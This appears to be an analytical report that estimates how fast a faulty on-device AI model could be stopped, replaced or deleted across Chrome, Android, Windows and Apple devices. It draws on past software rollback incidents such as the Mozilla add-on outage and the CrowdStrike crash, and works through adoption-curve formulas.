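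Mozilla fixed the problem with a new certificate that had the same name and key as the old one, which made the existing signatures valid again. A small Mozilla add-on installed the certificate and made Firefox recheck all add-ons. Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) explains why the fix took almost nine hours to produce. An engineer had to drive to the secure site where Mozilla keeps its main signing key offline, the first certificates were slightly wrong, and each attempt took an hour or two to test. Eric Rescorla, who wrote the account, was then Firefox's chief technology officer and had measured the patching of OpenSSL in 2002.

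Mozilla sent the repair through its experiments channel, which browsers checked every six hours. They checked its other channel for such changes every 12 hours, so a browser left open received the repair three hours sooner on average. Most users had the repair 6 to 12 hours after Mozilla sent it, or roughly 15 to 21 hours after the certificate expired. On Monday, some users still had neither this repair nor the point release that followed.

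The experiments channel missed several groups:

- people who had turned off experiments or the sending of usage data to Mozilla
- everyone using Firefox on Android, which had no such channel
- some users of a long-term version of Firefox that other organizations had built and distributed
- people on networks that intercept encrypted traffic, which blocked the installation
- people with very old versions

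Mozilla released corrected versions of Firefox for computers and Android within 48 hours of the failure. In a notice, it told people with versions 47 to 60 to install a repair themselves, and it kept adding instructions over the following days. The last fix came out on May 24, twenty days after the failure.

Some people switched on data collection only to get the repair, so Mozilla received data that they had not wanted to share. Mozilla announced in *What we do when things go wrong* (2019) that it would delete a week of usage data collected from all users, starting with the morning of May 4. Those data would have shown how quickly the repair spread, so only the rough figure of 6 to 12 hours remains.

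For some people, the repair also came too late to restore everything. Their add-ons worked again, but had lost stored data.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells the Falcon sensor, a security program that runs on companies' computers and looks for signs of an attack. The company released new versions in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It released the sensor's AI models the same way. But the sensor also fetched small files of detection rules, so that CrowdStrike could react quickly to new methods of attack. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) shows that the company didn't release these files in stages, and that customers' choice of sensor version didn't apply to the files.

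At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike released a new version of one of these files for Windows. It contained a rule that needed 21 pieces of information, but the sensor supplied only 20. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), earlier files had not exposed the mismatch because their rules accepted any value in the 21st place, so the sensor had never tried to read it. The new rule made the sensor look for a 21st value, and it read past the end of the list. Part of the sensor runs in the core of Windows, where such an error crashes the whole computer.

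CrowdStrike restored a good file at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after releasing the bad one. Computers that were off or offline throughout that time were not affected. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the bad file had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows devices, which averages about 109,000 for each minute the file was available.

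Withdrawing the file did not fix those machines, because each had its own copy on disk. The sensor's driver loads early in Windows startup to catch malware that also starts early. On these machines, the driver loaded the bad file and Windows crashed again, often before the machine had connected to the network and downloaded the good version.

CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised people to restart the computer so it could try again to download the corrected file, preferably over a network cable, which connects faster than Wi-Fi. If the computer still crashed, somebody had to start Windows in safe mode, which loads only the essential drivers, and delete the faulty file. An encrypted disk could also need a recovery key. This process was slow for companies with thousands of laptops in employees' homes.

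Three days after the crash, CrowdStrike introduced automated ways to repair machines. On July 23 it added the file to a list of known threats, which let some computers with a strong connection recover without help.

By late on July 24, nearly six days after the release, the number of Windows sensors online was more than 97% of what it had been the week before. On July 29 the figure was about 99%, close to normal, since the number usually varies by around 1% from week to week. Reaching 99% took almost eleven days, 200 times as long as the bad file had been available.

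These percentages cover all Windows sensors, including those on computers that never crashed, so they make the recovery look more complete than it was. If half of the computers with the sensor crashed, 3% offline means that 6% of the crashed computers were still down, or 15% if only a fifth crashed.

Mozilla took almost seven times as long as CrowdStrike to send its correction, but most of its users had working add-ons again within a day. Firefox still started and connected to Mozilla's servers. How quickly a maker sends a correction is a poor guide to how long the repair takes if the fault stops devices from receiving it. An AI model that gives bad answers would normally leave the phone or computer able to connect, as the Firefox fault did, though a correction can't undo what people have already done with those answers.

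### When to skip the stages

CrowdStrike has since introduced staged rollouts for its detection rules and lets customers decide when to receive them. If it had first sent the July 19 file to 1% of the same machines, and had still taken 78 minutes to react, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Staged rollouts also delay good files for the other 99% of machines, including files that protect against an attack already under way.

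A rough calculation shows when that price is worth paying. Let p be the chance that a change contains a fault that the first stage would reveal, and C the harm this fault does to one device. Let h be the hours for which the maker holds the change back from the other devices, and r the harm that each hour of waiting does to one of them. Holding it back is then worthwhile if

p × C > r × h

The number of devices doesn't matter, because it multiplies both sides. Suppose a crash puts a computer out of use for 48 hours and one rule file in 10,000 causes a crash. The left side is then about 17 seconds of lost use per computer. A one-hour stage is worthwhile if an hour without the new rules does less harm than losing the computer for 17 seconds. That was almost certainly true for the July 19 file, because its purpose was to collect data on possible new attack techniques.

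For Mozilla, by contrast, each hour of waiting left affected users without add-ons for another hour. If a botched repair had left them without add-ons for one more day, a one-hour stage would have reduced the expected delay only if the chance of botching the repair was above 1 in 24. Mozilla went on to release eight versions of its repair add-on and six point releases, some to serve older versions of Firefox and others to correct defects in earlier repairs. Mozilla's investigators linked those defects partly to haste and a lack of testers, so a short stage might have been reasonable even in an emergency.

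A staged rollout catches only the faults that somebody notices in the first group. In November 2019, Google switched on an experiment in released versions of Chrome that suspended tabs when another window covered them. Tech Monitor reported that Google had tried the change on 1% of users and seen no harm. But at companies where many employees run Chrome on a shared server, the tabs turned white, and thousands of people couldn't work. A 1% sample includes few such companies, and their complaints are easy to miss when Chrome works for millions of other users.

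The experiment began on a Tuesday morning and Google rolled it back late on Thursday night, according to Packt Hub. Browsers could fetch the correction within half an hour, but Google took two and a half days to send it. Microsoft also spent about two days detecting and diagnosing its 2020 game fault before it sent out the setting. Faster delivery would have made little difference in either case.

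Makers can also let the device undo a bad change automatically. Chrome saves the last settings that worked and goes back to them after repeated crashes, three in a row in one of Chromium's tests. This once failed on new installations, which had no saved settings and kept using the bad ones. Chromium's *Have Chrome apply client-side defaults when the safe seed is empty* fixed this by making them use the browser's built-in settings. If CrowdStrike's sensor had gone back to its previous rule file after a few crashes, many of the 8.5 million computers might have recovered without a network connection or a visit from a technician. But the device has to detect the failure, as with Android's spare copy of the system, and a white tab in a browser that is otherwise running normally probably wouldn't trigger the fallback.

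## Estimating how fast an on-device AI model could be withdrawn

No maker seems to have published how long it took to withdraw an AI model from people's phones or computers. Makers have paused individual AI features, as Apple did in January 2025 with its summaries of news notifications, but they haven't reported how quickly the change reached devices. The times below are therefore estimates, based on how fast other software updates have spread.

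A model could spread more slowly than those updates because it is a much bigger file. Chrome's model takes up about 4 GB, according to Android Authority. One of the Windows patches in the 2006 study by Gkantsidis and colleagues required at most 800 kilobytes, about 1/5,000 of that size.

### Stopping, replacing and deleting

A maker that withdraws a model may want devices to stop using it, to use a corrected model instead, or to delete its files. Suppose the model on a phone gives dangerous advice about medicines. The maker can stop people from using it with a small setting that turns off the features that rely on it, but people then lose those features until a better model arrives. A replacement keeps the features working, but each device has to download a large file first.

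Deletion matters most when the model file itself is a risk, for example because the model can reproduce private data from its training. Turning off the features that use the model would leave the file on the disk, and someone could still extract the data from it.

A device can reach these goals at different times. According to Google's *About Android AICore*, Android phones keep the old model for up to three days after an update so that they can go back to it if the new one fails. Deletion can therefore come up to three days after replacement.

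The goal also determines which devices to count. A laptop lying unused in a drawer counts only if the maker has to delete every copy of the model, rather than just stop its use.

### How each model reaches a device

The main models that come with an operating system or browser reach devices by four routes. Gemini Nano is Google's small language model for phones and browsers, and Phi Silica is Microsoft's equivalent for Windows.

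| Model | What delivers a new version | Tied to the system version? | What the device has to wait for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's system model | An update to iOS, iPadOS or macOS | Yes, according to Apple's documents | Apple's pacing, enough battery charge and a restart |
| Gemini Nano in Chrome | Chrome's component updater | No | A browser start and a full download |
| Gemini Nano on Android | AICore, a system service | No, but it needs Android 14 or later | A background download |
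| Phi Silica and other Windows AI components | Windows Update, in separate packages | Not to the yearly version | The latest monthly update, then the package |

Apple's route for withdrawing a model is probably the slowest. In February 2026, Apple told developers that its model would change when a person updated to iOS 26.4. Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* advises developers to use one set of instructions for the model in versions 26.0 to 26.3 and another from 26.4 on, so an app identifies the model by checking the system version. A June 2026 reply in the developer forum thread *On-device model capabilities, limits, and versioning* also describes the model as part of the system and mentions no way for an app to keep using an older one.

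A reader's comment on the blog NatashaTheRobot is evidence against this. The reader reports that testers of the first iOS 26 beta received a new model through the Apple Intelligence settings, without a new system version. If Apple can also do this on released systems, it could replace a model much faster than the estimates below suggest. But a comment about one beta is weak evidence, and Apple's later instructions to developers suggest otherwise.

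Chrome's model doesn't depend on the browser version. Malyschkin (2025) reported in *Nano not downloading* that a download wouldn't start, and a Google employee suggested checking for an update to "Optimization Guide On Device Model" on Chrome's components page. Google can therefore replace the model through the component updater.

On Android, AICore manages the model for all the apps that use it, as Google's *Gemini Nano* explains. Jetstream's *Android AICore Migrates to System Services* (2026) reports that AICore changed from an ordinary Play Store app to an Android system service around June 10, 2026. Changing the model doesn't require the phone maker to build a new version of Android, so it avoids the slowest steps of an Android update.

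Microsoft updates its AI components separately from Windows feature updates, according to its *Windows Copilot+ AI components*. But the August 2026 package described in *KB5124880* (2026), which installs automatically, requires the latest cumulative update for Windows. A computer that fails to install its monthly update, as some did in May 2026, would probably miss a corrected model too.

### What the estimate assumes

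Update data can predict the speed of a withdrawal only if five things are true:

- The model travels by the route in the table.
- Devices connect within days, for long enough to download it.
- Nobody has to consent to the change.
- The devices that makers count as active represent all the installed copies.
- The device removes the old file.

The evidence for the routes is good for the makers' own models, with some doubt about Apple's, but it doesn't cover models that other companies put in their apps. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020) examined 46,753 Android apps and found on-device models in 1,468, or about 3%. An app can download its model separately or include it in the app package, in which case correcting the model requires a new version of the app. *Applied Federated Learning* (2022) describes how even a simple change to a mobile app can take weeks or months to reach enough users, some of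 whom rarely update.

When an app uses the maker's model, its developer can fix a fault more quickly if it lies in the app's own instructions to the model. Apple suggests that developers keep these instructions on a server and have the app fetch them at launch. The developer can then return to earlier instructions without updating the app or the model. The developer could also add a warning or block a topic this way, though this wouldn't correct the model for other apps.

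The next assumption, that devices connect for long enough, is less likely to hold for a model than for a patch. A 4 GB file takes about 11 minutes to download at 50 megabits per second and almost two hours at 5 megabits per second. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) explains that every update is a full download, because the numbers in two versions of a model can differ so much that sending only the changes would save little. An interrupted download resumes if the browser opens again within 30 days.

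The makers' servers could also limit the speed. If a billion computers needed a 4 GB model within one day, Google would have to send about 370 terabits per second on average. Over a week, the average would still be more than 50 terabits per second. Google would probably have to stage such a replacement over several days even if it were certain the new model worked. A setting that turns the old model off is so small that this limit hardly applies.

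According to Google's page, Chrome checks for a new model when the browser starts, whereas the general component updater also checks every five hours. If Chrome checks for the model only at startup, someone who restarts the browser every 14 days waits a week on average before the download begins. If the model also follows the five-hour schedule, the wait is a few hours. Chrome checks daily for LoRA weights, which are small additional files that adapt the model to one task, such as proofreading. Google could therefore correct a fault in one of those files quickly, even in a browser that stays open.

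Once the new model is on the disk, Chrome switches to it without a restart. Chrome skips the initial check for free disk space if a model is already there, so a fairly full disk doesn't block the replacement, though it would block an iPhone update. If the disk fills up further, Chrome deletes the model, which also ends its use.

On Android, the AICore service and its model can arrive at different times. In an early case on the Pixel 8, 9to5Google reported that the model didn't start downloading immediately after Google updated AICore. Google had earlier advised leaving the phone charging on Wi-Fi overnight. A count of phones with the newest AICore could therefore overstate how many have the newest model.

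Chrome and Windows install new models without asking. Malwarebytes reported in May 2026 that Hanff, a critic of the practice, considers it a likely breach of EU privacy law. If a regulator agreed and required permission for each download, replacement could slow considerably. In the 2009 comparison of browsers, Firefox, which asked users to accept an update, leveled off at 85%, while Chrome, which didn't ask, reached 97%. The same objection would be harder to make against turning off or deleting a model, because neither puts new software on the computer.

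On Apple's devices, owners can postpone the update that carries the model. The adoption figures for iOS already include those who do.

Counting only active devices works fairly well when the goal is to stop people from using the model, because a phone that hasn't contacted its maker for a month probably hasn't been used much either. The main exception is a device used offline. Google advertises, for example, that Gemini Nano can summarize text and suggest replies in airplane mode. When the goal is to delete the model, counting only active devices can greatly overstate progress, as in the earlier example of the 1,000 laptops.

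Deleting the old model file isn't always permanent. In *How to disable the browser from downloading model files* (vvanglro hulk, 2025), a Chrome user reported that the model's folder came back after they deleted it by hand. A Google employee replied that Chrome downloads the model whenever a website calls one of the functions that need it. Google would therefore have to stop offering a faulty model before deleting it, or the next website to call one of those functions could trigger another download.

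Since February 2026, Google has been rolling out a setting that removes the model and stops further downloads, according to Android Authority. Windows owners can remove only one of the system's nine AI components, the image generator, according to Notebookcheck's *Windows 11 ships nine AI components, you can delete one* (2026), and Microsoft hasn't said whether a later update brings it back. Mac owners can recover about 7 GB by turning off Apple Intelligence, according to Cuevas's *How to Prevent Chrome Browser from Downloading 4GB of Local AI Model*. A maker can't count on many people using these settings to delete a model.

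### Copies out of reach

A computer that never goes online keeps its model, whichever route the maker uses. The maker can prevent this only by giving the model an expiry date in advance. Chromium (2021) lists expiry among the reasons for removing Chrome's smaller prediction models, such as those that help the browser decide how to load a page. The code doesn't show whether Gemini Nano also expires.

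Making a model stop working 30 days after its last connection would limit how long any offline copy could remain in use. But people who depend on offline use, such as a ship's crew, would lose the model even when nothing was wrong with it. The limit would fail if someone set the device's clock back, unless the maker protected against that.

Administrators can keep the model off the computers they manage or delete it from them. The US Defense Department's security guide for Chrome, which STIG Viewer (2025) reproduces, tells administrators to block the model's download, so computers that follow it have no copy to withdraw. Edge has a similar policy, and Microsoft's *Settings for GenAI local foundational model* explains that blocking the model also deletes any existing copy, without a browser restart. A company with good management tools could therefore remove the model from its connected computers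 within hours of hearing about a fault.

But administrators can also turn off all component updates, which stops model downloads too. A computer that already had the model would presumably keep the old version instead of receiving the corrected one.

New and reset devices are another source of old copies. Phi Silica is part of Windows on Copilot+ PCs, which have a special processor for AI. A laptop that leaves the factory with a faulty version and sits in a shop for six months still has that version when its buyer first switches it on. It should get the correction soon after going online, but a maker trying to delete every copy has to wait until all such laptops have been switched on and updated.

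Backups can bring back an old file in the same way. If the device then connects, the next update check should replace it. An updater can't replace or delete a file that someone has copied to another computer. *Mind Your Weight(s)* concluded that, for any common function, attackers could easily find models to steal from apps. People can also legally keep open models such as Gemma 4, which Google (2026) publishes for anyone to download. A maker can stop distributing such a model but can't withdraw copies people run in their own programs.

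### The formula

The share of copies that a correction has reached is the sum of the shares on each platform:

R(t) = Σ s × F(t − L)

R(t) is the share of all copies that the correction has reached t days after the maker learns of the fault. Each platform has a share s of the copies and an adoption curve F. L is the number of days the maker needs to decide what to do, build the correction, test it and get it through the first stages of release. F is zero before day L.

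L depends heavily on the goal. In the cases described earlier, Mozilla took almost nine hours to produce its add-on repair, and Microsoft spent about two days detecting and diagnosing a fault before it sent out a setting. Turning a model off could take about as long, if the developers have already built a switch for it. Returning to an earlier model could also be quick, because the maker has already tested it. Google's *Chrome OS Ml Service* shows that a team can control which version of a model component each ChromeOS device requests.

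Replacing the model with a newly trained one takes longer. The maker has to find the cause of the fault, train a replacement and check it for new faults. Other files that work with the model may also have to change. Each new version of Chrome's base model needs new LoRA weights. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* tells developers to train a separate adapter, a similar kind of additional file, for each version of Apple's model. If Apple replaced its model quickly, apps with their own adapters might lose the features that rely on them until developers trained new ones.

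Regular release dates can add to L. Microsoft lists 13 dates on which it updated AI components for Windows 11 24H2 and 25H2 between April 25, 2025, and April 30, 2026. The gaps between them ranged from 16 to 63 days and averaged 31. A correction finished at a random moment in that year would have waited almost 18 days, on average, for the next date.

Microsoft probably wouldn't wait that long in an emergency. On January 13, 2026, it updated only Phi Silica, and only on computers with Intel processors, which suggests that it can release a single component by itself. Computers on version 26H1 might still have to wait. Microsoft released one version of Phi Silica for 24H2 and 25H2 on February 24, and for 26H1 on March 26. The next version also reached 26H1 about a month after the others.

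The old model that Android keeps can shorten L, but only for faults noticed within three days of an update. Bad medical advice might go unnoticed for weeks, and the phone would then have to download gigabytes again.

### Ranges for each platform

The times in the table start from the release of a correction, so they exclude L. Because the figures come from other updates, the ranges show what different comparisons would imply, not statistical margins of error.

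| Platform and route | Half-time, days | 90% time, days | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, switch that stops the model | Up to 3 | Up to 9 | Chitika's count of Chrome 22 |
| Chrome, new model | 3–15 | 9–246 | Chitika; Nappa and colleagues |
| Android, new model through AICore | 3–20 | 9–80 | Chitika's Chrome count; TelemetryDeck on iOS 26.5 |
| Windows, new AI component | 1–7 | 2–23 | Vernon on Known Issue Rollback; Microsoft's internal patching goal |
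| Apple, point release | 19–23 | 75–85 | TelemetryDeck on iOS 26.5 |
| Apple, yearly version | 61–66 | 262–514 | TelemetryDeck on iOS 27; Apple's counts of iOS 18 |

The figures for a Chrome switch assume that Google can turn off the model's features through Chrome Variations. They are based on the 2012 count, in which 22% of browsers had a new version after a day. If 22% of the remaining browsers update each day, half will have updated in about three days and 90% in about nine. The count included the wait for a restart, and the switch also requires a restart.

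The upper figures for a new model in Chrome come from Nappa and colleagues, who also counted copies of the browser that people rarely opened. The lower figures are more relevant to a maker trying to stop the model's use, and the upper figures to one trying to delete every copy.

No published curve shows how quickly Android phones update AICore or its models. The lower Android figures therefore assume that phones update as quickly as Chrome did in 2012, and the upper figures assume that they take as long as iPhones and iPads took to install iOS 26.5. AICore probably updates faster than iOS did, because it doesn't have to wait for a restart or for Apple's deliberate delay, but more slowly than Chrome did, because the download is large and may happen only at night.

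On Windows, the lower figures come from the setting that reached 145 million computers in 20 hours. The setting was a tiny file, so a model would take longer. The upper figures assume that the computers just meet the goal Microsoft once set for its own devices, which was to update 95% within 30 days, and that a constant share of the remaining computers updates each day. Household computers could easily be slower.

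The point-release figures for Apple cover only devices already on iOS 26 or later. A little over half of those devices had iOS 26.5 after about 20 days, and nearly nine tenths had it after about 75 days.

Apple would have little reason to wait for the next yearly version of iOS to correct a dangerous model. On the day it released iOS 27.2, it also updated two older versions, with iOS 26.7.2 and iOS 18.7.11, according to MacRumors. It could put a corrected model into several such updates at once, so the last row of the table is a better estimate for an ordinary improvement than for an emergency correction.

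### A worked total

Suppose a fault affects models on all four platforms, perhaps because their makers trained them on the same flawed data. In this invented case, 40% of the faulty copies are in Chrome, 30% on Apple devices, 25% on Android phones and 5% on Windows. The makers all release corrected models on the same day.

To keep the calculation simple, a constant share of the remaining copies updates each day on each platform. The average wait is 5 days for Chrome and Windows, 12 for Android and 33 for Apple's point release. All of these values give times within the ranges in the table. With L left out for the moment, the share of copies reached t days after release is

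1 − 0.45 × exp(−t/5) − 0.25 × exp(−t/12) − 0.30 × exp(−t/33)

The correction reaches half of the copies after about 7 days and 90% after about 40. The next table adds L and a ceiling that is the same on every platform. Each entry gives the half-time and then the 90% time, in days since the makers learned of the fault.

| L | Ceiling 100% | Ceiling 95% | Ceiling 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 8 and 41 | 8 and 60 | 10 and never |
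| 7 days | 14 and 47 | 14 and 66 | 16 and never |
| 30 days | 37 and 70 | 37 and 89 | 39 and never |

Every day of preparation adds a day to both times. If the makers need a month to train and test a new model, most of the wait for the first half of the copies passes before any device can download it. In that case, turning the model off first would help far more than speeding up the download.

The ceiling on the share of copies that can be reached has almost no effect on the time to reach half of all copies, but a large effect on the time to reach 90%. If 5% of copies are out of reach because they are offline or can't receive component updates, reaching 90% takes 19 days longer.

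Nine tenths of the copies remaining after 40 days are on Apple devices. If Apple installed the update automatically on the first day and cut the average wait from 33 days to 12, the time to reach 90% of all copies would fall from about 40 days to 21. Halving the wait on Chrome and Windows instead would cut the time to reach half of all copies from 7 days to 5, but leave the time to reach 90% unchanged.

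The result also depends on the invented shares. With 60% of the copies in Chrome and 10% on Apple devices, withdrawing 90% of the copies would take about 22 days. True shares would give a better estimate, but the makers don't publish how many copies of their models exist.

Neither milestone measures how much the faulty model is used in the meantime. In the original case, with a ceiling of 100%, the average copy remains in place for 15 days after the correction is released, about twice the half-time, because the copies that are slow to update raise the average. If each copy gave one dangerous answer in every 1,000 days of use, a million copies would give about 15,000 such answers after the release, plus 1,000 for each day of L.

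### Models are mostly on newer devices

The devices that can run these models aren't typical of the devices counted in most adoption figures. AICore needs Android 14 or later, so the 43.6% of active Android devices on older versions in Sharma's report can't have its version of Gemini Nano. Many phones on newer versions don't have it either, because availability varies by phone model. Google planned to introduce Gemini Nano 4 on flagship phones in late 2026, and flagships tend to get the longest and most frequent support.

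This greatly affects the ceiling, because most Android phones that no longer get security patches run versions too old for AICore and so have no copy of the model to withdraw. Using the whole population would count them as failed withdrawals.

Apple's two counts of iOS 26 allow a rough correction for iPhones. If a constant share of the phones still on older versions updates each day, both counts imply that the average wait is about a fifth shorter for recent iPhones than for all iPhones.

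Apple introduced its on-device language model in 2024 for the iPhone 15 Pro and the iPhone 16 range, so the phones that have it are mostly recent. If these phones also install point releases a fifth faster, Apple's half-time falls from 19–23 days to about 15–18, and its 90% time falls from 75–85 days to about 60–68. In the worked total, this would cut the 90% time from about 40 days to 34. The correction is uncertain because new phones may update faster due to who owns them, in which case it would shrink as the phones passed to other people.

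Microsoft's Phi Silica model at first ran only on Copilot+ PCs, which use Windows 11, so the quarter of Windows desktops still on Windows 10 did not affect how quickly Microsoft could withdraw it. Microsoft has since made the model available on computers without the special processor found in Copilot+ PCs, so it will gradually spread to a more typical mix of computers.

Chrome weakens the effect more, because it runs on older computers and still updates itself on Windows 10. Its on-device model requires at least 22 GB of free space, an unmetered connection, and either four processor cores with 16 GB of ordinary memory or a graphics processor with more than 4 GB of its own memory (Google, 2024). A gaming computer from 2017 could meet these requirements, while a cheap laptop from 2025 with 8 GB of memory could fail them.

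The slow decline of Windows 10 is a poor guide to how fast Chrome's model could be withdrawn, because Chrome downloads the model without help from Windows. The speed depends on how often people open Chrome. It also helps that the first download normally starts when a website or feature requests the model, so the copies start out on computers that people are using.

Some of those computers will later fall out of use. Chrome can delete the model if the computer hasn't met its conditions for 30 days, and these may include using the model's functions. But Chrome has to be running to delete it, so an old desktop stored with Chrome closed keeps its copy. The upper figures from Nappa and colleagues fit such machines better than the 2012 count does, although many of the machines they studied weren't powerful enough to receive the model.

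The advantage of newer devices will also fade as today's phones and computers age. Google doesn't say whether it will keep sending corrected models to Chrome on operating systems it no longer supports. If it stops, a computer could keep running a faulty model after its last browser update, even if it connects to the internet every day.
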